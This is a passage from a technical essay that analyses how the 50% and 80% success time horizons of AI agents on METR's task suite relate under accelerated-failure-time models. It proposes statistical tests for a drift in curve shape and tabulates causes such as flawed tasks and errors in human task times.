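The 80% line is then the 50% line delayed by a constant time, whatever the shape of f. In the table of six generations, ability rises by ln 2 per generation, so the delay is two generations. The 80% horizons of generations 3 to 6 equal the 50% horizons of generations 1 to 4.

Both predictions hold if the 50% horizon grows exponentially, because it then grows by the same factor over any period of a given length. For a single pair of success rates, the predictions would also agree if growth sped up and slowed down in a cycle exactly as long as the delay. But each success rate has its own delay, and only exponential growth makes the predictions agree for all of them.

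They diverge when growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose the ratio is a quarter, and the doubling time of the 50% horizon then falls from 7 months to 4.3.

| | Before | After, constant ratio | After, constant delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7 months | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Delay | 14 months | 8.6 months | 14 months |
| T80/T50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The last ratio matches the one measured for Opus 4.6, but this is weak evidence for a constant delay because the 50% horizon was already doubling about every four months when earlier agents had ratios around 0.2.

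The delay is constant only if ability rises steadily. If developers start to improve ability faster, the delay shrinks even on a bent scale, so release dates alone can't distinguish the two models. Plotting horizons against ability instead of release date avoids this problem. On a bent scale, the 80% curve is then the 50% curve moved sideways by ln 4, however unevenly ability has grown. On a straight scale, the two curves also keep a constant ratio. The two predictions differ most for agents with horizons of roughly 2 to 30 minutes, so those agents would provide the clearest test in METR's data.

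### Testing for a drift in shape

A test for a real break should compare one slope for all agents with a slope that changes steadily with release date. In the second model,

1/β_j = a + b × d_j,

where d_j is agent j's release date in years. The 50% horizon then gains 2b doublings a year on the 80% horizon. Standard AFT models leave no room for such a drift. *Time-To-Inconsistency*, for instance, applies them to language models under adversarial attack, and in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) the explanatory variables can change μ but not σ.

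Earlier comparisons by METR and by Nguyen and Fithian tested a shared slope only against a separate slope for each agent. Separate slopes add 25 parameters for 26 agents, and the estimates are noisy enough to hide a trend. A slope that drifts steadily adds only one parameter. If it predicts results on held-out task families better than a shared slope does, especially near the 80% horizon, the curves have probably changed shape.

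*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) includes a version of this check for a wider range of work. It uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, and fits one slope for the whole period or, as an alternative, a separate slope for each quarter. But Nguyen and Fithian note that the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success on those tasks, which makes the ratio of horizons very sensitive to the slope (β). The 80% horizon is 1/256 of the 50% horizon at β = 0.25 and 1/1,024 at β = 0.2.

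The test should also allow for a nonlinear difficulty scale. Researchers can fit one nonlinear curve f for all agents and let only its multiplier β change with release date. If the drift appears with a linear scale but disappears with a nonlinear one, it was caused by assuming that the scale was linear.

One way to look for a break is to plot success at fixed task lengths, as Nguyen and Fithian do. Each line in their plots shows how the log odds of success change with release date for one task length, and the lengths run from 15 seconds to 16 hours in roughly fourfold steps. On a straight scale with a shared slope, the lines are parallel and almost evenly spaced. A flat range brings particular lines closer together at every date, as it does for 4 and 15 minutes. A drift towards flatter curves would bring all the lines closer together over time. The plot can show this drift only if the slopes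 can change, because a shared slope keeps the lines parallel by assumption.

**How uncertain is the drift?** METR resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, according to Barry's note for METR, but a test for drift needs the same resampled tasks for every agent. If one family of long tasks is easier than its listed human times suggest, it flattens the curves of all the strongest agents, and resampling separately for each agent treats this as several independent signs of drift. Separate resampling also overstates the uncertainty from errors that affect all agents equally, because these errors cancel in the trend but still widen each agent's interval.

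Joint resampling also shows whether the result depends on a few tasks. With 79 families, a given family is missing from about 37% of resamples. If the drift disappears whenever a particular family is missing, that family should be examined. Each resample should also redraw the human times within their margins of error. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

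Even a good test would miss small drifts. If 26 agents came out at regular intervals over three years, and each estimate of 1/β had an independent standard error of 0.2, the 95% margin of error for the difference in growth rates would be about ±0.17 doublings a year, or half a doubling over the whole period. Errors shared by the strongest agents would widen the margin.

A quantile-quantile plot compares two agents at more than two success rates. Each success rate, such as 90%, 80% or 70%, gives one point, with the older agent's horizon on the horizontal axis and the newer agent's on the vertical axis. Under the AFT model, every horizon grows by the same factor, so the points lie on a straight line through the origin. On logarithmic axes, that line has a slope of 1, but if σ has changed, the slope is the new σ divided by the old one. Zhao's fits imply a slope of 1.43 between Claude Opus 4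 and Opus 4.6.

Other causes give different patterns. In the example with an eight-hour limit, raising the half-life from 4 to 16 hours gives a line that has a slope of 4 until the newer agent's horizon reaches eight hours, then goes flat. A range over which difficulty stays flat produces a sudden jump. But these patterns can appear only if the fitted curves are flexible enough to show them. Two logistic curves always give a straight line on logarithmic axes, whatever the data.

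Researchers can also estimate the 80% horizon separately, using only tasks of similar length. Barry did this with local regression and with a simple average of success over tasks within a factor of two in length. The local regression predicted held-out results about as well as METR's logistic curve. If the logistic and local estimates of the 80% horizon show different trends, a divergence between the 50% and 80% trends may come from the logistic curve.

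Both horizons should also lie well inside the range of task lengths in the suite. It is reasonable to require tasks at least four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, where a log-logistic curve with β = 1 predicts 20% success. The longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours, so the 50% horizon would have to be below 7.5 hours. In Zhao's fits, GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon is slightly too long, at 7.75 hours, and those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are longer still. These three agents have the lowest ratios, so none of the evidence for a recent divergence meets the requirement.

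The shortest tasks create the same problem for old agents. If an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, a 50% horizon under four seconds means an 80% horizon under one second, which is shorter than any task in the suite. Trends that begin with the weakest agents therefore rely on extrapolation at both ends.

For strong agents, researchers could compare the 80% and 90% horizons instead, since both are short enough to measure. The AFT model predicts a constant ratio between them too. But the signal is weaker, because a change in 1/β that moves the 50% and 80% horizons apart by 2 doublings moves the 80% and 90% horizons apart by only 1.17. The 90% horizon is also more sensitive to flawed tasks. With Zhao's slope, it is about 18 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is within the flat range of difficulty.

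**Errors in human task times can look like a drift.** To check for this, researchers can simulate agents whose curves all have the same shape, add realistic errors to the task times, and apply the same test. Any drift that appears must come from the errors. Barry puts the typical error in the logarithm of human time at 1.05 for researchers' estimates and 0.78 for one person's timing, which falls to 0.55 for the average of two. By a rough calculation, if the true slope is 1 and task lengths are evenly spread on the logarithmic axis, errors of 0.55 raise the fitted 1/β to about 1.05, and errors of 1.05 raise it to about 1.16. As agents improve, their results depend more on long tasks with estimated times. This shift alone could widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons by about 0.2 doublings, a fifth of the change between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

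### Telling the causes apart

The next table lists the main reasons why the two horizons might stop growing in parallel, or appear to.

| Cause | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change towards flatter curves | grows faster than the 80% horizon | grows more slowly, and may shrink | slope drifts with release date, including on a bent difficulty scale |
| Little progress on one kind of task | slows down | slows down more | fit each kind of task separately |
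| Rising reliability ceiling | grows slightly faster for a while | grows much faster for a while | track success on the very shortest tasks |
| Fixed budget | stalls first | catches up, then stalls | repeat the failed tasks with a larger budget |
| Flat range of difficulty | jumps | makes the same jump later | fit one bent scale for all agents |
| Steep range of difficulty | slows down first | slows down later | fit one bent scale, then try a larger budget |
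| Stray failures on easy tasks | appears too long | appears too short | estimate success near 80% from tasks of similar length |
| Errors in human times | appears too long for the strongest agents | appears too short | time more people on the long tasks, and simulate the errors |
| New set of tasks | shifts up or down | may shift by a different factor | run old and new agents on the same tasks |

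ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the unpublished records needed to check whether more skilled people worked on the harder tasks. If their skill changed sharply at some task length, the difficulty scale would bend there even if the tasks themselves got harder at a steady rate.

If a change in shape survives these checks, repeated runs can help show whether it comes from differences between tasks or from within tasks. In the model Zhao uses, if β falls while the within-task shape k stays the same, tasks have become more unequal in difficulty for the agent. If k and β fall by the same factor, the change lies within tasks.

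Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, Zhao's estimate of β fell from 0.87 to 0.61, and the estimate of k rose from 1.3 to 1.9. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the curve for each individual task became steeper, but the overall curve became flatter because Opus 4.6 succeeds reliably on some long tasks and rarely on others. However, the estimates of k are too uncertain to show that k rose, and interpreting k this way also depends on the prefix assumption.
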